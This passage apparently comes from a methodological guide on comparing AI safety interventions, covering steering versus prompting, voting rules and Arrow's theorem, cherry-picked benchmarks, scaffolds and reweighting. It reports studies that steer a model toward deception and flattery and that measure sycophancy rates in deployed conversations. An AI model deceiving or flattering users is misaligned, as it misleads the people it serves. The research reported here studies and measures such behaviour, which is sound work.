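Comparisons of activation steering with prompting show larger differences between conditions. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried to make Llama 3.1 8B display 50 behaviours, and an AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the intended behaviour. These are the average scores for four of their five categories:

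| Category | Steering | Prompting | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Average of the four | 70.2 | 83.8 | 85.0 |

Steering and prompting each win two categories, but steering wins by 2 or 3 points and loses by 22 and 38. Using the better method in each category would raise the average by 1.2 points over prompting alone and by 14.8 over steering alone. Even the 1.2-point estimate is optimistic, because it uses the same scores to choose the methods and to measure the gain.

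Steering also had larger side effects. Steered answers scored 44 for relevance, compared with about 80 for prompting, and 49 for coherence, compared with 88. Both scores fell as steering became stronger, so averages over many trials depend on which strengths the researchers included. A high score for misaligned behaviour means the model deceived or flattered more, so the study compares ways of inducing such behaviour. The better method for reducing it could be different.

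*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models, using 15 measures of the intended effect, side effects and reliability. The ranking of the methods changed from one side effect to another. The figures below are for the smaller model. The first two columns of numbers show how much more strongly the answers expressed an intended concept, and the last two show losses in quality on English prompts. All use scales from 0 to 2.

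| Method | Gain in English | Gain in four other languages | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 1.09 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Prompt Steering uses instructions written by a language model, and LoRA trains a small set of additional weights. The other four methods steer internal signals. A-PSR produced the strongest effect, and prompting caused the smallest losses. FLAS beat prompting in English but had less than half its effect in the other languages.

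Yang and colleagues also averaged eleven side effects with equal weights. On both models, any steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also had a larger average side effect. A user who needs a very strong effect might still choose A-PSR over prompting and accept the losses that come with it.

### Ranking three or more methods

With three or more methods, counting wins can fail to produce a ranking at all. Suppose methods E, F and G have these invented rates of misbehaviour:

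| Condition | E (%) | F (%) | G (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 3 |

E beats F in conditions 1 and 3, F beats G in conditions 1 and 2, and G beats E in conditions 2 and 3. Each method therefore beats one rival in most conditions and loses to the other, a pattern political theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

A cycle can mislead a team that replaces its method whenever a new one wins in most conditions. The team would replace E with G, G with F, and then F with E, returning to its original method after three apparent improvements. Ranking methods by their average rates can't produce a cycle, and here G ranks first at 6.7 per cent, followed by F at 7.0 and E at 7.7.

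In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found a cycle in real results from a formal logic test. They compared language models by majority vote across three measures (accuracy, speed and brevity) rather than across conditions. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. By searching through sets of three measures, they found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects.

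One way to avoid cycles is to rank the methods within each condition and average the ranks. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points for each place, and it gives the same order as the mean win rate. But the order of two methods can then depend on a third. Suppose three conditions rank H first, J second and K third, and two conditions rank J first, K second and H third:

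| Method | Average rank with K | Average rank without K |
|---|---|---|
| H | (3 × 1 + 2 × 3) / 5 = 1.8 | (3 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 5 = 1.4 |
| J | (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 1.6 | (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 1.6 |
| K | (3 × 3 + 2 × 2) / 5 = 2.6 | – |

J is ahead of H when the comparison includes K. Removing K puts H ahead, even though no result for H or J has changed. In the two conditions that J wins, K comes between J and H, which doubles J's lead from one place to two.

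Gordienko and colleagues give a real example from a history test with 15 models. Claude 3 Opus ranked ahead of GPT-3.5 until they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude dropped a place in the speed ranking and GPT-3.5 did not. They found such reversals in 44 of 57 subjects. Adding a weak baseline to a safety study could change the order of the leading methods in the same way.

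### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can avoid all such problems. For methods and conditions, the theorem says that with at least three methods and two conditions, no rule that uses only the rankings within conditions can have all these properties:

- **It always works:** every possible combination of rankings leads to a complete overall ranking without cycles.
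- **It respects agreement:** if one method beats another in every condition, it also ranks higher overall.
- **It ignores other methods:** the overall order of two methods depends only on how the conditions rank those two.
- **No condition is a dictator:** no single condition always determines the overall order.

Majority voting lacks the first property, because it can produce cycles, and average ranks lack the third.

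The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two methods, such as using an intervention or doing nothing. Majority voting then has all four properties, apart from possible ties. It can still be a bad rule for safety, because it ignores the size of each effect.

The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use more information than rankings. Averaging misbehaviour rates always gives a complete order, and the order of two methods doesn't depend on a third. But averaging requires one percentage point to mean the same in every condition. Researchers sometimes rescale the results in each condition so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0. This makes the scale depend on which methods are included, so adding a very bad method can again change the order of the others.

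### Comparing voting rules

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, proposed eight voting rules for benchmarks with many tasks. They differ mainly in which parts of the rankings they use:

- **Plurality** counts only first places, so a method that comes second everywhere gets nothing.
- **Borda** gives equal weight to each step in the ranking, while **Dowdall** gives more weight to steps near the top.
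- **Threshold** prefers the method that comes last least often, which is a form of worst-case rule for ranks.
- **Baldwin** repeatedly removes the method with the lowest Borda score.
- **Condorcet** chooses the method that beats every other in a majority of tasks, if there is one.
- **Copeland** subtracts the number of rivals that beat a method from the number it beats.
- **Minimax** prefers the method whose heaviest defeat by any rival is smallest.

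Rofin and colleagues applied five of these rules to GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks with 30 and 22 systems respectively. On GLUE, all five rules gave the same winner as the ordinary average. On SuperGLUE, Borda and Minimax did too, but Copeland, Plurality and Dowdall did not. The human baseline on GLUE rose by up to 13 places under some rules.

They also measured how often a new system changes the order of two existing ones. Starting with two random systems, they added the rest one at a time and counted the changes, averaging over 50 repetitions:

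| Rule | Changes on GLUE | Changes on SuperGLUE | Tied systems on GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Minimax | 2.9 | 1.1 | 21 |
| Plurality | 5.3 | 2.0 | 25 |
| Borda | 8.0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Dowdall | 9.1 | 4.2 | 0 |

Minimax looks more stable than Borda, but it left 21 of 30 systems tied. Copeland is a better compromise here, with few changes and few ties. The average has no changes because it uses the scores themselves, but the tasks in these collections use different measures of success.

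Zhang and Hardt (2024) used Arrow's theorem to study such benchmarks and, as Gordienko and colleagues note, pointed to a trade-off between diversity and stability. If every task ranks the methods in the same order, the overall ranking is stable, but additional tasks add little information. If the tasks disagree, we learn more about where each method works, but the overall ranking becomes more sensitive to the aggregation rule and to which other methods are compared. An unstable ranking can therefore be a sign that the conditions are usefully varied and that a single ranking summarizes them poorly.

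### Leaving some methods unranked

Researchers can also use a partial order instead of a complete ranking. A partial order ranks one method above another only when the evidence supports that order under a wide range of preferences, and leaves other pairs unranked.

The results of Yang and colleagues can be treated this way. Their figures for the smaller model cover 13 methods, including the six shown above. On English prompts, Prompt Steering had a stronger effect and smaller losses of relevance and fluency than seven of the others, so a user who cares about these three measures has no reason to choose any of them. Comparing the rest in the same way leaves a shortlist of Prompt Steering, LoRA, LoReFT and A-PSR. The choice among these depends on how much relevance and fluency a user would give up for a stronger effect. In the other four languages, LoReFT leaves the shortlist because LoRA did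 better on all three measures, and a simpler form of prompting is added because it preserved fluency best. These comparisons ignore sampling error, so small differences could be due to chance.

Stochastic dominance applies the same idea to the distribution of results over conditions. A method's performance profile shows the share of conditions in which it meets each possible limit on misbehaviour. Method X has first-order dominance over method Y if X's profile is never below Y's and is above it somewhere. The profiles of A and B cross, so first-order dominance doesn't rank them.

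Second-order dominance can rank more pairs because it adds an assumption about harm: each additional percentage point of misbehaviour is at least as bad as the one before. With equally important conditions, X then dominates Y if the sum of its worst k rates is no higher than Y's for every k, and lower for at least one. For A and B the sums are:

| Worst k conditions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
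| Method A | 38 | 47 | 54 | 59 | 63 | 66 |
| Method B | 12 | 22 | 30 | 36 | 41 | 45 |

B has the lower sum every time. Anyone who accepts the assumption about harm and weights the six conditions equally should therefore prefer B, even if they disagree about exactly how harmful each rate is. A team with a hard limit of 5 per cent would reject the assumption, because for that team a rise from 4 to 6 per cent matters more than a rise from 12 to 38.

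Ranking methods by dominance can't produce cycles, and the order of two methods never depends on a third. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem because dominance can leave some pairs of methods unranked. Its weakness is that a higher rate in just one condition, even by a small and possibly accidental margin, prevents X from dominating Y, however much better X does elsewhere.

### When majority voting gives a consistent order

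Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, but real results often have more structure. Gordienko and colleagues describe three patterns that guarantee a majority ranking without cycles. For the first two, the guarantee also requires an odd number of voters.

1. **Single-peaked rankings:** the methods can be arranged in a line so that each voter has one favourite and likes methods less the further they are from it in either direction.
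2. **Group-separable rankings:** any set of three or more methods can be split into two groups so that each voter ranks one whole group above the other.
3. **Near-consensus:** any two voters disagree about the order of at most one pair of methods.

Single-peaked rankings are plausible when the "methods" are different strengths of one intervention. Bas and Novak found that steering usually worked best at a moderate strength and less well at lower or higher strengths. Suppose five conditions have their best results at strengths 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5, and results get steadily worse away from those points. Compared with any other single strength, the median, strength 2, then gives better results in at least three of the five conditions. It could still work very badly in the condition where strength 5 is best.

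Gordienko and colleagues tested how often majority voting gives a consistent ranking, using 3,486 combinations of models and measures, each applied to 57 subjects. It did so in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for random rankings. But four of their six measures were slightly different versions of accuracy, which naturally agree. Rankings were always consistent with three accuracy measures, but in only 81 per cent of cases with one accuracy measure plus speed and brevity. Consistency is therefore less common when the measures represent real trade-offs. The three patterns were also rarer with more models.

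Any of these patterns guarantees a consistent majority ranking, but such a ranking can also occur without them. In another collection of 80 datasets, only four had one of the patterns, but 40 gave a consistent majority ranking. In 21 others, one model beat all the rest, although there was no consistent full ranking. For the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues recommend the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, which gave a useful shortlist in 18 of them. For methods E, F and G, this group contains all three, so the team would have to choose by some other criterion, such as the average rate or the worst case.

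### When different rules agree

Different rules can also give the same order. Wang and Deng (2026), in *DashArena*, ranked eight sources of interactive data dashboards, seven AI models and a set made by people, on 120 tasks. An AI judge compared the dashboards in pairs. Wang and Deng summarised the results with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source i a strength θᵢ so that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

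They then tried the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses a normal distribution instead, and the simple average win rate. All three methods ranked the models in the same order. Giving each topic equal weight swapped only two models, whose scores were too close to separate reliably.

This agreement is partly a mathematical consequence of the design. Eight sources form 28 pairs, so 120 tasks allow 3,360 comparisons, and Wang and Deng had usable results for all but 35. When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model must rank the sources in the same order as their average win rates, because fitting it makes each source's expected number of wins equal its actual number. These two rules could therefore have disagreed only because of the missing comparisons. The Thurstone–Mosteller model can give a different order even with complete data, but it usually doesn't because its curve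 is so similar to Bradley–Terry's. The agreement of all three is good evidence that the choice among them doesn't matter here, but weak evidence about rules that use the size of each difference.

Changing the outcome measured had a much larger effect than changing the voting rule. Grok 4.3 was clearly last in the judge's comparisons, but 84 per cent of its dashboards loaded correctly, the second-highest share among the seven models. GLM-5.2 was among the top three in the judge's comparisons, but only 74 per cent of its dashboards loaded. No voting rule applied to the judge's preferences could have shown this difference in reliability.

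## How much depends on which conditions and baselines were chosen?

Every summary and ranking rule described so far takes the grid of results as given, so if researchers choose conditions, baselines or runs because they make one method look good, these summaries and rules will all tend to favour that method.

Suppose a method changes misbehaviour by zero points on average, but its true effect varies between conditions with a standard deviation of 8 points. A team measures the effect exactly in 12 conditions and reports only the best six. These are typical results:

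| Summary | All 12 conditions | The six reported |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in misbehaviour | 0 points | −6 points |
| Share of conditions that improve | 50% | 89% |
| Worst condition | +13 points | −1 point |
| Between-condition spread | 8 points | 5 points |
| Estimated chance of harm in a new condition | 50% | 13% |

If the bad results are left out, a hierarchical model would get the average wrong and also understate the uncertainty, because the omission makes the spread look smaller.

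### Choosing the conditions

*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the choice of datasets affects the ranking of methods. It compared 13 forecasting methods on different subsets of 13 datasets. Papers on new forecasting methods typically use three to six datasets. By choosing four datasets to favour a method, a researcher could rank 46 per cent of the methods first and 77 per cent in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40 per cent. These figures do not measure how often researchers select datasets this way.

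In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) found similar instability in language tasks. They averaged the scores of about 55 models over each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks from SuperGLUE's eight. Six models came first at least once, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings. Many of the models were variants of one design, so some of these changes probably reflect very small gaps in score.

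They also examined Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs. The model with the best overall score didn't come first on any of the tasks they list. Leaving out one task changed the overall winner in two of the four cases they show.

Dehghani and colleagues use the term "benchmark lottery" because a method's success depends partly on whether its strengths match the tasks a field happens to use. A standard benchmark stops individual researchers from picking their own tasks, but the shared choice can still favour one kind of method, even if nobody cheats. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, require a model to relate two or more pieces of text. This suits transformers, the design behind most current language models, because they can process the texts together.

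### Win rates in published studies

Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, looked for signs of selection in 28 studies published between 1994 and 2025. The studies concern feature selection, which means choosing the input variables that a model should use. For each study, they calculated the share of datasets on which a newly proposed method beat every baseline. The average was 78 per cent, but it fell over time:

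| Period | Datasets per study | Baselines per study | Reported win rate | Win rate if all methods were equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 to 2009 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 100% | 43% |
| 2010s | 6.9 | 2.9 | 75.7% | 36% |
| 2020s | 11.0 | 7.7 | 68.5% | 16% |

The last column gives the win rate we would expect if all methods were equally good. If a study compares one new method with two equally good baselines, the new method has a one in three chance of beating both. With nine baselines, its chance is one in ten. Some studies proposed several methods, and a win by any of them counted, so the column divides the number of new methods in each study by the total number of methods, then averages over studies. The reported win rate is more than 50 points above this figure in both the earliest and the latest period, so the decline doesn't show that researchers now make more modest claims.

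Ebiele and colleagues also fitted a linear regression, in which the numbers of datasets, baselines and new methods explained 33 per cent of the variance in win rates. Only 25 of the 28 studies have a win rate, and only five of those are from the earliest period. With so few studies, three variables unrelated to win rates would explain about 13 per cent of the variance on average, and the standard correction for this lowers the 33 per cent to 23. The regression also can't separate the effect of selection from that of the field maturing, since beating the baselines was probably easier in the early years.

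Two other observations are more worrying. Ebiele and colleagues note, without quantifying the difference, that independent comparisons of the same methods give more mixed results than the papers that introduced those methods. Also, only six of the 28 studies reported how the new method compared with using all the input variables. Leaving out that baseline is like testing a safety intervention against several alternatives but never against no intervention.

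High published win rates can also arise even when every study is honest. Suppose 20 teams each test a worthless method in six conditions. By chance, about two of them will see at least five wins. If only those two teams publish, the method will have won in at least 83 per cent of conditions in every published study.

### Weak baselines and lucky runs

Most methods have settings that researchers can tune, such as the strength of a steering intervention. Suppose the score varies across plausible settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 50 settings will be about 4.5 points above the average setting, and the best of five about 2.3. A team that tries 50 settings for its own method and five for the baseline gives its method an advantage of about 2 points. Choosing the settings on separate validation data prevents luck from inflating the final score, but it doesn't remove this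 advantage, because the larger search finds settings that actually perform better.

Stronger baselines have overturned some claims of progress. Ebiele and colleagues describe a 2022 re-evaluation in which Shwartz-Ziv and Armon found that older methods based on decision trees outperformed deep-learning models for tabular data, even on the datasets from the papers that had introduced those models. Ebiele and colleagues point to limited tuning of the tree-based methods as one way such comparisons become unfair. In forecasting, Roque and colleagues cite work in which a one-layer linear model beat much more complex transformers on several datasets. The sparse-probing study had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its new probes' win rate fell by more than half once the baselines could also read the whole text.

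Luck in individual runs can have a similar effect. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied five tasks, including image classification, language understanding and predicting how protein fragments bind. They changed one source of randomness at a time, with 200 seeds for each source within the training process. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing a network's random starting weights usually caused less than half as much, and repeating the search for good settings caused about as much as changing the weights. The total variation was about as large as a typical published improvement, so a researcher could produce an apparent advance just by choosing a favourable run.

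Many researchers tune a method once and then repeat only the training. Their results are correlated because every repeat shares whatever was lucky or unlucky about the chosen settings. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging even unlimited repeats gives an estimate only as precise as one from two independent repeats. Bouthillier and colleagues found that repeating training with only the starting weights changed, however many times, was at most about as precise as two complete repetitions that included tuning.

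They also simulated how often comparisons lead to the wrong conclusion. They counted an improvement as meaningful if the better method would win at least three quarters of paired runs. Comparing a single run of each method falsely declared an improvement about 10 per cent of the time and missed about 75 per cent of meaningful improvements. A test based on the share of wins in 50 paired runs reduced these error rates to about 5 and 30 per cent.

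### Choosing the measure and the summary

Researchers can also decide how to score the results after seeing them. Dehghani and colleagues give an example from recommender systems. Some papers used one standard metric and others used another, and the same methods ranked in opposite orders under the two metrics.

*Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) reanalysed an existing comparison under every combination of four choices: the datasets, the performance measure, the treatment of missing results and the rule for producing an overall ranking. Depending on the combination, almost any method could reach almost any rank. The ranks varied less, but still a great deal, when the study imitated a researcher who optimises one choice at a time instead of searching every combination.

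The ranking rule and the treatment of missing results tended to matter considerably less than the other choices, but still mattered in many settings. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the choice between averages and win counts may matter less than what goes into them.

### Construct validity

Even an unselected set of tests can mislead if the tests measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the quality it is supposed to measure. Their 29 expert reviewers covered papers from leading conferences up to 2024.

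Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53 per cent had some evidence of construct validity. About 12 per cent relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking test items from whatever data are easily available. Only 7 per cent relied entirely on random sampling. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

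Convenience sampling can produce a test that is easier than the task it is meant to represent. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers.

With safety benchmarks, researchers also often disagree about what a word such as "harmlessness" means, so two teams can choose different tests in good faith and reach different conclusions about which intervention makes a model more harmless. Researchers can check whether tests of the same property agree with each other (convergent validity) and differ from tests of other properties (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach to 56 AI benchmarks.

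### The scaffold study

*Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study of AI agents by David Gringras, shows how several of these choices affect a safety result. Gringras asked six language models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. One scaffold, ReAct, lets the model use simple tools. Another adds a critic that reviews the answer. The third, map-reduce, splits the question into parts, sends each to a separate copy of the model, and combines the replies. The study includes 60,112 scored responses.

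On average, the tool-using and critic scaffolds each lowered measured safety by 0.8 points, within the margin of 2 points that Gringras had registered as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, but its effect differed greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Effect of map-reduce on measured safety (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | −19.3 |
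| BBQ | Avoiding social bias | about −8.5 |
| Sycophancy | Resisting pressure to agree | +0.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | +8.4 |

Using only the first two benchmarks would have given an average loss of about 14 points, while using only the last two would have given an average gain of about 4. The results also depend on the choice of model, since the sycophancy average of +0.4 combines a fall of 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 with a rise of 18.8 points for Llama 4.

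Gringras also reports that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 per cent of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5 per cent. Much of the benchmark's share reflects differences in difficulty between tests, which cancel out when scaffolds are compared on the same test. The gap between the two figures therefore overstates how much the choice of benchmark affects comparisons between scaffolds.

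#### Answer format

Part of the harm from map-reduce may come from the test format. Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. Gringras checked the prompts that the separate copies received and found signs of answer options in at most 4 per cent of them. Putting the options back recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of the loss for four models on TruthfulQA and BBQ, but none of it for Llama 4. Restoring the options also altered the prompt in other ways, so we can't tell exactly how much of the loss was due to their absence.

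A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 questions on five models. These are the shares of safe or correct answers:

| Questions | Multiple choice (%) | Open-ended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4 | 76.2 |

The format even changed which model looked least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57 to 42 per cent on multiple-choice questions, while Opus led by 75 to 60 per cent on open-ended ones. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, but a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of format from that of scoring. Either way, someone choosing the less sycophantic of the two would pick a different model depending on which set of results they used.

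#### Failed answers and scoring rules

How Gringras scored unreadable answers changed the sign of one result. With the tool-using scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro's measured safety on multiple-choice questions fell by 1.6 points if these answers counted as unsafe, but rose by 0.6 points if they were left out. The scaffold had made unreadable answers more common, so leaving them out hid part of its effect. Counting them as unsafe is reasonable for a developer who needs a usable answer, but it mixes formatting errors with bad behaviour.

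Scoring rules had larger effects. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by searching for keywords. When Gringras later rechecked five exploratory findings with a language-model judge, four of them shrank greatly, changed direction or disappeared. For instance, the measured rate at which the scaffolds leaked information was 39.3 per cent with the keyword method and 4.4 per cent with the judge.

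*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras's earlier post about the study on the forum LessWrong, gave the format gap for BBQ as 16.2 points, and the revised paper gives it as 4.8. The post also describes a bug in the program that extracted answers, which created a false gap of 48 points on one test. The scores had looked normal, and Gringras found the bug only by reading the raw answers next to their scores.

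### How much do the remedies help?

Preregistration meant that Gringras had to report that several predictions were wrong, just as OpenAI's researchers had to report that their forecasts failed the main test. But a registered plan can still contain a bad test. Gringras's original sycophancy questions turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so Gringras replaced them in an addendum to the plan. A researcher can also register conditions that earlier, unpublished experiments have shown to be favourable. A plan is therefore more convincing if it says what the team had already tried.

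**Equal tuning budgets** remove the advantage a new method gets when researchers tune it more than the baselines. Dehghani and colleagues recommend limiting how much tuning researchers can do, partly so that results depend less on who has the most computing power. Equal numbers of trials aren't always fair, because twenty trials may be plenty for a method with one setting to tune and far too few for a method with eight. Showing how each method's score improves with the number of trials would let readers compare the methods at their own tuning budget.

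Repeating the whole tuning process gives the most reliable comparison but takes much more computing. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours of computing for 100 repetitions with new tuning each time, and 21 hours when they tuned once. They recommend that teams able to tune only once vary everything else, including the data split and the order of the training examples. On some tasks, this was almost as good as repeating the tuning, while on others it was only as good as two full repetitions.

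**Multiverse analysis** means running every defensible version of an analysis and reporting all the results. Gringras tried 18 versions that differed in which benchmarks and models they included and how they treated unreadable answers. Map-reduce significantly reduced measured safety in all 18. The critic scaffold had a significant effect in 15 and the tool-using scaffold in 12, so conclusions about those two depend more on the analyst's choices.

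All 18 versions agree, but a multiverse analysis tests only the choices that researchers think to vary. Each version either included all four benchmarks or left out one of the two on which map-reduce did no harm on average (sycophancy and XSTest/OR-Bench). None left out TruthfulQA, and the published effects imply that doing so would shrink the average loss from 7.3 points to about 1.5. All 18 also used the same multiple-choice answers, so comparing them couldn't reveal a problem with the answer format. Because they analyzed the same responses, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 18 independent studies would be.

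**Sampling conditions by a stated rule** is the most direct way to deal with selection. Researchers would list the eligible models, tasks and failure types, then draw conditions at random, perhaps with a fixed number from each group. In the example at the start of this section, the average change over six randomly chosen conditions would have an expected value of zero and a standard error of 3.3 points. Reporting the best six of 12 conditions typically gives an average improvement of 6 points, but about 3 per cent of random samples of six would show an improvement at least that large.

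Sampling conditions at random can't correct for an unrepresentative list. If the list contains only English multiple-choice tests, every sample from it will too. Even a random draw from all published safety benchmarks would reflect what researchers have found interesting or easy to test, and might include very few situations that are common in actual use.

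## How can results be weighted towards the settings that matter?

A team that knows where it will use a method can give more weight to the conditions that are common or important there. These target weights set how much each condition counts in the average, and they add up to 1.

### The weights in an unweighted average

An average always has weights, even if nobody chose them. If a team tests a method in 18 reward-hacking conditions and six sycophancy conditions, reward hacking gets three quarters of the weight in a plain average. The team may have run more reward-hacking conditions only because they were cheaper.

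*GEO-Bench* (2026) compares methods for pushing an item up the rankings that AI systems produce, using 729 items from five datasets. One dataset supplies 399 of the items, so it has 55 per cent of the weight if every item counts equally and 20 per cent if every dataset does. The RAF method does well on that dataset and badly on two others. Its average gain is 0.026 if every dataset counts equally. If every item does, its average gain is 0.097 and it moves ahead of two other methods.

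Near-duplicate tests also give extra weight to the ability they share. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined a public leaderboard that averages six tests for 4,576 language models. Scores on two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, have a correlation of 0.96, so the average counts nearly the same ability twice. When Sha and Zhao drew the six weights at random, the top model changed 38 per cent of the time. The model that leads with equal weights comes 441st on the mathematics test.

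In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents to occupations in the United States. Most of the tasks involve computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6 per cent of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4 per cent of the tasks and legal work for 0.3 per cent, although people in both fields do most of their work on computers. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance largely to the convenience of programming tasks, which are easy to specify and check.

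Whether these weights are bad depends on the target setting. In a June report on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) put computing and mathematical occupations at roughly 30 per cent of use. A benchmark dominated by programming is therefore a better guide to current use than to the whole economy.

### Direct standardisation

Direct standardisation replaces the accidental weights with chosen ones. Each condition's result is multiplied by its share in the target setting, and the products are added:

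standardised result = π₁p₁ + π₂p₂ + … + πₖpₖ

Here πᵢ is the weight of condition i and pᵢ is the result in that condition. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to compare disease rates in populations with different age structures.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automated classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which users asked for advice about their own lives. The 12 per cent of these conversations that were about relationships had a sycophancy rate of 25 per cent, so they contributed 0.12 × 25, or 3 points, to the overall 9. The other 88 per cent contributed the remaining 6 points, so their average rate must have been 6 / 0.88, or about 6.8 per cent. If 70 per cent of the conversations on a dating company's chatbot are about relationships, the standardised rate is 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 6.8, or about 19.5 per cent.

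Spirituality had a higher rate of sycophancy than relationships, 38 per cent, but fewer sycophantic conversations, so its share of conversations must have been below about 8 per cent. Anthropic focused further training on relationships because that subject had the most sycophantic conversations. Comparing rates alone would have favoured spirituality.

Reweighting usually makes a result less precise. Suppose a test has 450 items of one kind and 50 of another, and the target setting contains both equally often. The standardised average then gives half its weight to the 50 items. If results vary equally within each kind, this average is only as precise as a simple average of 180 items. In *GEO-Bench*, 216 of 276 pairs of methods differed significantly with equal weight for each item, but only 160 did with equal weight for each dataset, probably in part because precision was lower.

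### Common support

Weighting cannot supply results for a condition that nobody tested. Direct standardisation works only within the common support, which is the set of conditions in which every method under comparison has results. Huang gives an example from AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 attempts by four AI agents at web tasks. The tasks fell into four groups, and the agent based on Llama had no attempts at the group that involved images. The four agents therefore could not be compared on all four groups without guessing the missing results.

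Huang dropped the image tasks and gave the other three groups equal weight. The agents stayed in the same order, with Claude ahead of GPT-4o by 30.0 to 27.6 per cent. But the new comparison covers only those three groups, so it doesn't apply to a user who needs an agent for image tasks, where GPT-4o had the highest success rate.

If the untested share of the target setting is small, a team can calculate how bad the missing results would have to be to reverse the overall comparison. Suppose the six conditions in the table for methods A and B cover 90 per cent of the target setting in equal parts. B's lead of 3.5 points in those conditions contributes 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15 points to the overall comparison. A would overtake B only if its rate in the untested 10 per cent were more than 31.5 points lower than B's.

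Standardisation also assumes that a method has the same effect in the tested and real versions of a condition. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) lists this assumption alongside common support. The assumption fails if, for example, the "Spanish medical questions" in a test are short and tidy while real patients write long, confused messages. Weighting by language and subject can't correct for that difference.

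### Break-even weights and the sign-flip radius

In the six-condition table, A's rate of misbehaviour is one point lower than B's in each of the first five conditions and 26 points higher in the sixth. If the sixth condition has weight w and the other five share the rest equally, then

A's average − B's average = 26w − (1 − w) = 27w − 1

A and B tie when the sixth condition's weight, w, is 1/27, or 3.7 per cent. A is better if w is lower, and B is better if it is higher. With equal weights, w is 16.7 per cent and B leads by 3.5 points. The split of the remaining weight among the other five conditions doesn't affect the result, because A's advantage is the same in all of them.

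The sign-flip radius, which Huang defines for pairs of AI agents, extends this idea to any number of conditions. It is the smallest change in the weights that removes the leader's advantage:

radius = smallest value of |π₁ − π₁⁰| + … + |πₖ − πₖ⁰| for which π₁d₁ + … + πₖdₖ ≤ 0

The starting weights are π₁⁰ to πₖ⁰, and dᵢ is the leader's advantage in condition i. The new weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. If the leader is ahead in every condition, no weights can reverse the result, so the radius is infinite.

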